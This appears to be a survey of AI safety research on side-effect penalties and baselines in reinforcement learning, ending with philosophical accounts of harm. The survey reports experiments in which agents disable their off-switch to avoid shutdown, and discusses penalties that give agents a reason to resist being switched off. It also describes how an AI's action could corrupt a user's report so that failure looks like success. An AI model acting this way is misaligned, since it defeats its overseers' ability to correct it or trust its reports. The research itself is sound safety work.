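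However, comparing the two states immediately after an action misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline has been reset to include a vase on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent makes one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. Krakovna and colleagues give each state a rollout value

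RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the state itself, s₁ is the state after one step of doing nothing, and so on. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and let γ be 0.9. In the baseline rollout the vase stays whole and the value is 1. In the actual rollout it is whole for two steps, which gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The difference of 0.81 counts against the agent as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. The AUP experiments compared rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses whatever happens after that step.

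Turner and colleagues calculate how much of the penalty can be missed without rollouts. In their example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seems to make little difference. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 250 − 249 = 1, while comparing disabling with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

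Rollouts require a model that can predict the results of doing nothing. They also work only if doing nothing is harmless, and it isn't for a car on a winding road.

### Sushi, vases and boxes

In the 2019 version of their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. The agent was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate learned value for every action in every state and so becomes unmanageable in a large world. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. On their scale, 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired behavior that the environment was built to reveal.

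Besides the sushi and vase environments, the experiments include a room where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. In a fourth environment, an off-switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch.

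| | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Box | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |
| Off-switch | All pass | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail if they count only losses | Not tested |

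Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. With the penalties that failed there, it scored 0 or close to it, so those penalties introduced a fault. In the box environment, the agent scored 0 without a penalty, so it needed one to behave well.

With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty passed the sushi test only because it had no influence on the agent's choice. The moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. It failed the box test for the same reason. Even after pushing the box to the right and back again, the agent would stand on the other side of it, so neither route was reversible and both received the maximum penalty.

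In the vase environment, the inaction baseline led to offsetting whenever the agent was penalized for taking the vase off the belt. Undiscounted measures that count only losses avoided offsetting, because the agent could still put the vase back and so had lost nothing. Discounted measures penalize the extra step that putting it back would take, and measures of absolute difference penalize gains as well as losses. With discounted attainable utility counting only losses, the agent offset in some runs but not in others, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning.

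For each combination they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the passes, because a failure means none of the eight values worked, while a pass may depend on a value that designers could have found only by scoring the side effects they had failed to specify. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

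Turner and colleagues ran similar tests in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards, though as few as five were sufficient. Their reward for an action a in state s was

r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i by taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The division puts the penalty on a common scale. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could collect no auxiliary reward at all, so the fraction was 1 and the agent received 1 − λ. At their setting of λ = 0.67 that left 0.33, enough to make finishing worthwhile. With λ above 1 the agent never finished.

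AUP with the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and rollouts passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues then changed one choice at a time:

| Version of AUP | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Stopped a pallet on its way to a person; disabled the off-switch |
| Inaction baseline | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Counting only losses | Disabled the off-switch |
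| No rollouts | Disabled the off-switch |

These results match those of Krakovna and colleagues on interference and offsetting, which makes it more likely that the baselines caused both. The results differ on the off-switch, which Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state agents left alone. This difference may be due to the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues could choose a much larger β. Their result for the inaction baseline also depended on the form of the interruption, and did not hold in another gridworld where the agent got stuck and the episode continued.

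### Larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* offered a harder test. Its worlds are grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead square with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are fragile and which a careless agent destroys. In the worlds with "spawners", which create new yellow cells at random, the surroundings also change even if the agent does nothing.

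The first penalty tested in the environment was a simple starting-state penalty, which penalized the agents by a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its original condition. Large penalties made the agents inactive. Near spawners, the sushi problem appeared again, in a world with far more states. The penalty rewarded the agents for clearing away newly formed patterns, and they preferred destroying a spawner in an empty region to letting it produce anything.

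Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife. Its environments had billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so learning 30 random auxiliary rewards was not practical and they used just one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning how its actions affected that reward before training on its task with the AUP penalty.

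They compared AUP with unpenalized PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a starting-state penalty similar to the earlier one. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where those cells would have been if the agent had never acted. The scoring therefore used an inaction baseline, while the AUP agents trained with a stepwise one.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Starting-state penalty |
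|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is close to what inaction would have produced, and penalizing departures from it works well against side effects. Near spawners the two states differ, and the agent penalized for departing from the starting state wandered erratically. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because AUP also uses a different deviation measure, but the pattern agrees with the gridworld results.

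Using more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one. Turner and colleagues tested their agents in the same worlds used for training. Side effects tended to rise as the number of training worlds increased, although even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO did. The penalty restrains only what the agent has learned to do, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while learning.

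The agent's behavior was still sensitive to the penalty's weight. At five times the usual maximum, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure with a different kind of penalty. When the researchers trained on the penalty alone, without the task reward, success fell to zero in every run.

### What later work added

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed a variant of relative reachability based on future tasks. In the formula Naiff and Goel give, the agent earns credit for being able to reach each possible future state, and the credit depends on the longer of the routes from the actual state and the baseline state. If a future task is 3 steps from the actual state and 5 from the baseline, it counts as 5 steps away, so the agent gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been. If the task is instead 8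 steps from the actual state, it counts as 8, and the agent loses credit. Naiff and Goel note that this variant is equivalent to relative reachability in worlds without chance.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the idea to language models. It keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, who compare each proposed action with a cautious one, such as doing nothing or deferring.

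Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, kept the stepwise baseline and worked on a different weakness, which is that an impact penalty can stop an agent from doing harm that people want it to do. Their gridworlds follow a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task is only to reach a goal square. Its side-effect penalty uses random auxiliary rewards, as AUP does, but counts only losses:

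(1/n) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))|.

They added an "empathy" reward, which applies the same values to the other person's situation:

(1/n) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, no-op)).

The agent can get trapped in a vat itself during training, so it learns that a trapped position has a low value and can apply that lesson to somebody else. Unlike the impact penalty, the empathy reward is itself an improvement objective, because it scores an action by how much better off the other person is than if the agent had done nothing.

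Two of their maps have a vat on the agent's shortest route, empty in one and holding a person in the other.

| Reward used in training | Empty vats left whole | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 100% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The agent with only a task reward rescued people by accident, because the vat was in its way. When Tong and colleagues moved the occupied vat off the route, it rescued nobody, while the agent with all three rewards detoured and still rescued 99.8%. The side-effect penalty alone protected the vats but left the people inside, since a person who stays trapped is no worse off than in the baseline.

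## Can one baseline avoid every known fault?

The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts performed best in the gridworlds because it led to neither interference nor offsetting. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described a fault those tests had missed. If a task requires the agent to start a harmful process, the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to stop the process afterwards.

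### The door and the red light

Suppose an agent has to go to the store and must open the front door to leave the house. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, work through, the wind then knocks over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Let a broken vase cost the agent 10 points, and let nothing else count. With a penalty on losses only, the agent pays:

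| Step | Stepwise, door left open | Stepwise, door closed | Inaction, door left open | Inaction, door closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it open or close it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk to the store | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. The rollout from the open door assumes that the agent does nothing more, so it ends with a broken vase, while the baseline rollout starts from a closed door and ends with an intact one. At the next step, the baseline already includes the open door and the coming accident. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the agent leaves it open if closing it takes any effort. The inaction baseline is still a house whose door nobody opened, so the agent receives a penalty at every step after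 the vase breaks, and it can avoid all of these penalties by closing the door in time.

In the red-light example, the agent must drive along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so it continues moving during a no-op. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead, and the agent must brake to avoid a collision, then accelerate again. Let the penalty for a collision be 100 points.

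| Action | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, gains and losses | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate away from A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Then drive through the light | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Or brake at the light | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pull away once the road is clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the collision when it sets off, whether or not the collision ever happens. From then on, the default is that the car hits the pedestrian. Driving on matches this default and adds no penalty, while braking delays the reward at B. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, saving the pedestrian also adds a penalty. With the inaction baseline, the default is that the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a good reason to brake.

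Braking undoes the agent's own acceleration, and closing the door undoes its opening. Both are offsetting, the behavior that the stepwise baseline was meant to prevent. That baseline kept an agent from putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after collecting the reward for rescuing it. Krakovna explains the difference between these cases by the purpose of the task. The agent rescues the vase to keep it safe, but it opens the door only to get to the store. No standard baseline includes this distinction. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline encourages both. The starting-state baseline avoids the conflict but brings back interference.

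Naiff and Goel also want the robot to close the door, but they use the age of an effect instead to decide whether the robot should undo it. They expect reversing old effects to cause harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those effects. If a robot has built a footbridge and people have since moved house to be near it, removing the bridge would not restore their earlier lives.

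### Letting the agent undo its work

Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline, allowing offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the purpose of the task. The reward then has to cover every state in which the task stays done, not only the moment of completion. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent received a single reward of 50 points for the rescue and then lost 2 points a step until it put the vase back. Suppose it instead earns 3 points for every step the vase spends off the belt. Each of these steps is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point, so leaving the vase off the belt for 16 steps earns 16 points, while putting it back after 3 steps earns 3.

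This requires designers to specify more, but Krakovna thinks that is reasonable. Nobody can list everything an agent should not do, but a reward function has to describe what the agent should do anyway, and that includes the effects that make up the task.

Where such a reward is impractical, Krakovna suggests resetting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the new baseline starts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to gain by putting it back. In the store example, the agent earns nothing between opening the door and reaching the store, so the baseline still has the door shut and the agent still has a reason to close it. The agent also needs inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end of the task. Otherwise it could reach the store just before the vase fell, and the new baseline would include the accident.

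The inaction baseline also has a technical drawback. Many reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The stepwise baseline fits this assumption because the agent can compute it from the previous state, but the inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed since the start. Krakovna proposes either drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or applying a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. The random draw requires a model of what happens if the agent does nothing, while the single penalty requires a model of everything the agent might do.

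Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding every state in which the task is done. Those states can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from offsetting may also make it accept those effects. Many tasks also have no finished state, because the agent earns reward gradually as it works.

The remaining objection is that the reward gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent receives a single reward of 50 points, it has nothing left to earn after the rescue. If it instead gains a net 1 point per step, switching it off after 3 of the 16 steps deprives it of 13 points, so it would sacrifice up to 13 points to disable the switch. This is a serious drawback because designers added impact penalties partly to make agents easier to correct.

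Resetting the baseline avoids the shutdown problem, because the agent still receives one reward. But this works only if rewards are rare, and Krakovna assumes they are. An agent rewarded at every step would reset its baseline at every step. This would be the stepwise baseline again, and the agent would have no reason to brake for the pedestrian.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem needs a new baseline, and they sketch one based on causes. The designers could use a diagram of what causes what to find everything that results from reaching the goal. The agent would have to leave those results alone but could undo its other effects. The vase's safety results from the rescue, so the agent would not undo it. The wind in the house results from the open door, not from being at the store, so the agent could prevent it. The sketch covers only tasks with a distinct goal state, and it assumes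 that somebody can supply the diagram.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

All of these repairs assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed in their first paper that this is false for a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline is always a crash. An agent that spills coffee over the seats therefore receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. A penalty that also counted gains would have the opposite fault of penalizing the agent for keeping the car out of the ditch.

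The same difficulty arises in any task that requires continuous control. The inaction baseline avoids it if the car is parked when the agent takes over. But as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then doing nothing from the beginning also ends in a crash.

Inaction rollouts make the problem worse because they model the agent as taking one action and then stopping. An agent that wants to jump has to predict a jump without a landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent will actually do next, for instance by assuming that it follows its current policy. At the red light, an agent that planned to brake would then receive no penalty for setting off, while one that planned to drive through would receive a penalty of 100. This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Once the car is moving, the stepwise baseline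 again includes the collision, so an agent that reconsidered at that point would have no reason to brake. Stuart Armstrong calls this conflict between earlier and later incentives time-inconsistency.

In chaotic environments, doing nothing may be safe, but any action will look like an enormous impact to an agent that compares its world with a baseline world. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement disturbs the air and eventually the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born and the history of the world changes.

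A smaller penalty weight does not solve the problem. Suppose that walking across a room produces a deviation of 100, nearly all of it from changes in the weather, and that breaking a vase on the way adds 1. If the task is worth 10 points, the agent will move only if the penalty is less than 0.1 points per unit of deviation. Breaking the vase then adds less than 0.1 points to the penalty, so the agent will break it to save a few steps. Lindner and colleagues add that better forecasting makes the problem worse, since an agent with a powerful physics engine can trace more of these consequences. They worry less about environments that react strongly only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because penalizing those actions does not interfere with ordinary work.

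Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in coarser terms, which removes some irrelevant differences. But coarse descriptions still include the weather, and an advanced agent may need to change its own description of the world to predict well. Lindner and colleagues therefore favor another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, comparing probabilities. If the agent's walk leaves the chance of rain on a given day next year at 30%, it has had no impact on the rain, even though simulations with and without the walk might produce different weather that day. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method built on this idea.

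Averaging over chance also discards information that an agent needs. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase. A person enters and has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over. The agent should not stop the person from breaking the vase, and it should not break the vase when the person wouldn't have. But if the agent kept the person out and broke the vase itself one time in ten, the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, so comparing probabilities would show no impact. They would prefer a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way as in the agent's world. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it outside a simulator.

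### Substitutes for inaction

One alternative is to replace the no-op with a policy that people trust. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road". The coffee stays in its cup under that baseline, so spilling it counts as damage. They add that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues would have experts design a safe policy, but this takes time and is not always possible.

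Alex Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation, suggested training a "dumber" policy and using its next action as the stepwise baseline. The penalty would then keep the cleverer agent's behavior close to the simple agent's. This approach needs no expert for each task, but the simple agent's mistakes become part of the baseline. If a simple driving agent runs red lights, the cleverer agent isn't penalized for running them too.

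The parties to a contract could also agree on a default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent's side effects relative to a null action or no-op named in the contract. The contract also lists the external things that count, such as ledgers, databases, security permissions and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes how one of these is likely to develop and the agent cannot reverse the change at once, by itself, within agreed limits on time and cost. This is easier than defining inaction for the whole world, but it leaves out harm to anything the parties did not list.

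Another possible default is to leave a person in control. Marklund and colleagues measure an agent against the value attained with no agent deployed, and they mention a closely related proposal made by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in 2021. In Kosoy's setting, an AI and its user share one set of controls, and at each step the AI either acts or hands the controls to the user. The baseline is the expected result if the AI always hands them over.

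Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" says that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than leaving the user to handle them alone. In simplified notation, the AI must satisfy

E[max(V(user) − V(AI), 0)] ≤ ε

where V(user) and V(AI) are the expected values of the outcome in one possible world if the user or the AI is in charge, E averages over possible worlds, and ε is a small tolerance. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the user would achieve 50 in either. An AI that achieves 90 in one and 40 in the other is better on average, by 65 to 50. But its average shortfall is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so it breaks the rule if ε is 1. The AI cannot use a gain in one world to make up for a loss in another.

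An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always handing control to the user. To do better, Kosoy suggests that it choose among actions the user might well have taken, a technique called quantilization. If the AI draws five such actions and picks the one that leads to the most hopeful report from the user, it will usually do better than the user would. However, an action could corrupt the report, so that the user announces success while the work is failing. If the user would take such an action 1% of the time, the AI will take it at most 5% of the time, because it has five chances to draw it.

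This could still be too risky for a hard task, because the user may have little chance of real success, and most of the apparent successes could then be false. Kosoy therefore has the AI act only for short periods, in which a disaster is unlikely, and consult the user's report again before continuing. Kosoy offers the scheme only to show that an AI could improve on a human baseline while staying near it, and notes that better strategies may exist.

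Staying near this baseline means the AI will almost never do anything that would not occur to the user, and Kosoy accepts that an AI without the restriction might perform better. The baseline's safety also depends on the person. On a winding road, handing the wheel to an alert driver is safe, but handing it to a sleeping passenger is no better than a no-op.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues base their future-task method on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. The method gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to reach future goals drawn at random.

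Without a baseline, this reward leads to interference. Suppose there is food on a plate, and somebody will eat it unless the agent steps in. Let F(0) be the probability that the future task requires the uneaten food, and F(1) the probability that it requires the empty plate. Keeping the food leaves both tasks possible and merely delays the one with the empty plate. By their calculation, the agent gains from taking the food away whenever

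F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the agent leaves the food alone only if a task with an empty plate is at least ten times as likely as one with the food.

Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary second agent. It starts from the state that the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced by now. Both agents pursue the same future goal, and the real one earns its reward only when both have reached it. After the meal, the imaginary agent can never reach a state with uneaten food, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when the world has no randomness and there is no task reward, no policy earns more than the baseline policy.

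The method handles the door by running the baseline policy from the beginning rather than from the latest step. The imaginary agent still has an intact vase, so if the real agent lets its vase break, it loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

In the sushi gridworld, the agent without a baseline took the dish off the belt in every episode, while the agent with one left it alone. Both avoided all side effects in the vase and box worlds and in a game that required collecting coins placed among two boxes. An agent that earned its extra reward only for being able to return to the starting state failed in the box world, as the unreachability penalty had. It also failed in the coin game, where collecting a coin also makes a return impossible.

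The exact method worked in small worlds but ran out of memory in a game with three boxes. Krakovna and colleagues also tried estimating the rewards with a neural network, which could handle larger worlds but was less reliable. With this version, the baseline reduced interference in the sushi world from 0.64 to 0.05 cases an episode. In the three-box game, the agent still caused about one side effect an episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

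It also leaves two of the earlier problems unsolved. The agent again has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and Krakovna and colleagues again rely on the task reward to prevent this, so the objections of Lindner and colleagues still apply. Somebody must also still choose the baseline policy, because the method takes it as given. If that policy crashes a moving car, the imaginary agent starts from a wreck, and the real agent has little reason to protect anything the crash would have destroyed.

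### What happens by default and what ought to happen

In the discussion below Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should first judge the baseline. An agent ought to stay close to the default when it is good but depart from it when it is bad, as with the pedestrian.

Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant only to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If somebody dies when the agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. To specify what should happen, designers would need human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Turner raised the same difficulty, asking "how do you know what should happen?"

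Shimi suggested comparing the results of braking and of driving on with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked the idea but thought it would lead agents to resist being switched off. A running agent that could avoid shutdown would count accepting shutdown as a large loss.

Krakovna's reply is convincing for an agent that nobody has deployed, because such an agent has caused nothing. The reply is less convincing for the stepwise baseline at the red light, where the default results from the agent's decision to set off. It also gives little guidance for an agent that has taken over a moving car. Somebody has to decide whether letting go of the wheel counts as causing the crash, and they can't settle that by forecasting what would happen. Philosophers who define harm by comparison with a default have to make a similar decision. "Following the road" is a better baseline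 than a no-op because it already includes a judgment about how a car should behave.

The choice of deviation measure also involves value judgments. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, measured against a plant that is not running. Suppose one process releases 10 kilograms of poison per batch and another releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. The agent chooses the poison unless the penalty weight is so high that it shuts the plant down. The fault is in the measure rather than the baseline, because the penalty depends on the size of a change and not on whether the change is bad. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

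Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument with a larger example. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison if change were measured by the mass displaced. A measure that ranks the two correctly has to reflect what people care about.

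Researchers disagree about how much of this information an agent needs. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that a measure has to include the information that a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine. Krakovna answered that a measure based on lost options can distinguish the two, since a death closes off more options, but agreed that impact measures are unlikely to work without any such information. Turner hoped to prevent AI systems from seizing power without it, but thought that preventing ordinary side effects would require it. A measure of lost options cannot determine how many pigeons are worth a cat. It may also miss the breaking of a vase on the other side of the planet, if the vase has no effect on what the agent could do.

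Naiff and Goel still think that an AI could learn what counts as a large impact more easily than it could learn human values in full. If it overestimates an impact, it will only be too cautious. People also agree more about how large an event is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. When people disagree, the AI can treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so.

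These advantages help an agent whose job is to change little. They help less with an improvement objective, which must also specify which large changes are improvements, and people with values as different as Gandhi's and Hitler's would disagree about that.

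## Is a person harmed when worse off than before, or worse off than otherwise?

Philosophers who define harm also have to choose a baseline. According to the temporal account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it, which is close to the inaction baseline for AI agents. Under non-comparative accounts, harming people means putting them in a bad state, such as pain or disease, regardless of how they were before or would have been otherwise.

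Suppose a patient's well-being is 60 on some scale. A disease would reduce it to 30, but a drug slows the disease, so the patient's well-being falls only to 45. The patient is then 15 points worse off than before and 15 points better off than without the drug. Hardly anybody would call the drug harmful, so defenders of the temporal account must add that the disease caused the fall and the drug did not. *What it means for an event to harm* defends such an account, combining a historical baseline with a test of causation. However, Richens and colleagues point out that formal methods for identifying causes also depend on asking what would have happened otherwise.

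*Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) examines two non-comparative accounts of harm. Seana Shiffrin defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice probably have no will but can still suffer harm, and that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming the child. Elizabeth Harman's account is closer to a list of bad states. Such an account could be developed by setting an acceptable level for each part of well-being, such as health or intelligence. But a brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence seems harmful, even though average intelligence is not a bad state.

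Harman's account also has trouble with partial improvements. If a doctor makes a very sick patient somewhat less sick, the patient is still in a bad state. Harman replies that the doctor did not cause this state, but only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg answers with the case of a wizard who replaces a torn-off arm with a new one that aches when raised. The wizard causes the patient to have an aching arm but does not harm the patient.

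The table applies the three accounts to the cases discussed below, along with Shiffrin's example of a billionaire who loses $1,000.

| Case | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? | Put in a bad state? | Is it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim breaks an arm that Joe would have torn off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Batman keeps golf clubs he meant to give to Robin | No | Yes | No | Most say no |
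| A clerk keeps golf clubs that Bob has paid for | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A billionaire loses $1,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Rabenberg: yes; Shiffrin: no |
| A child is born with a painful disease and could not have existed without it | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

### When a second attacker is waiting

Jim breaks a victim's arm at the moment when Joe would otherwise have torn it off. The victim is no worse off than he would have been without Jim's attack, so the counterfactual account implies that Jim did not harm him. Philosophers call this problem preemption, because one cause does its damage before another can. Rabenberg considers it fatal to the counterfactual account. The temporal account gives the expected answer, that Jim harmed the victim, because the arm was whole before Jim broke it.

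One defense, by the philosopher Neil Feit, is that several events can together harm a person even if none of them does so alone. If Jim had not attacked and Joe had not been ready to attack, the arm would still be whole. On this view, the person was harmed, but not by Jim alone.

Judith Thomson revised the account instead. In her version, people harm a victim if they cause one state and, by the same means, prevent another that would have been better in some way. Removing the victim from the better state counts as preventing it. Jim did harm because he took away a healthy arm. Thomson also imagines a villain who throws acid in a victim's eyes and a bystander who neutralizes some of it. The victim is left with dim vision, which both of them caused, but only the villain took away good vision.

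Rabenberg's counterexample to Thomson's definition of harm is a dying patient who can take one of two pills. One pill cures everything except a slight pain in the little finger. The other leaves the patient paraplegic but with no pain in the finger. A doctor who gives the first pill prevents the patient from having a painless finger, so the definition wrongly implies that the doctor does harm.

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but hold some events fixed. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. To measure the direct harm of Alice's theft, they imagine that Alice had not stolen the clubs but keep Eve's actual behavior, which was to take nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

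Which events to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the question. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In a second case, Alice shoots Bob, killing him quickly, and thereby prevents Eve from torturing him to death. The cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues obtain both answers by holding Eve's behavior fixed for the theft and letting it change for the shooting. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that this freedom lets a modeler tailor the result.

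### Failing to give somebody a benefit

The philosopher Ben Bradley raised the golf-club problem for the counterfactual account of harm. In the version that *Doing Harm* discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not decided to keep the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Intuitively, Batman only failed to benefit him.

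A defender can accept this result and add that harming somebody is not always wrong. Another reply is to choose the comparison more carefully. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action or policy, which the person asking the question has to specify. If the default is that people keep their own golf clubs, Batman did no harm. If Bob has already paid for his clubs, the default is that the clerk hands them over, and the clerk who keeps them does harm.

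The accounts without such a default give the same answers for Batman and the clerk, as the table shows, so they can't explain why people judge the two cases differently. The cases differ because Bob had a claim to the clubs. In a similar pair of medical cases, a patient dies untreated. Richens and colleagues use treatment as the default for a doctor whose guidelines required it, and no treatment for a bystander with no duty of care.

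A default based on duties comes close to deciding the moral question in advance. This is a problem for Rabenberg, who accepts Bradley's requirement that a definition of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Alastair Norcross draws a more radical conclusion, contextualism, which holds that whether an act counts as harm depends on the alternative that the people discussing it have in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues against Norcross that the standard account can still classify some acts as harmful without reference to a particular comparison.

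Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it. More narrowly, his examples suggest that an agent whose improvement objective is to leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been needs to know who is entitled to what. Without that knowledge, it will count every gift it does not make as a harm.

### A person who would not otherwise exist

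Both comparative accounts assume that the same person exists on each side of the comparison. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. The later child would be a different person. If the first child's life is worth living, her decision has not made that child worse off than otherwise. The child was not better off before, either, because it did not exist. Most people still think she had a strong reason to wait. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it also arises for policies that affect who will be born in later generations.

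On non-comparative accounts, the case can count as harm because the girl caused a child to be in a bad state. But every life includes some pain, so the same reasoning seems to imply that all parents harm their children. Harman replies that the benefits of life usually justify this harm, but may not when the parent could have given similar benefits to a different child without that harm.

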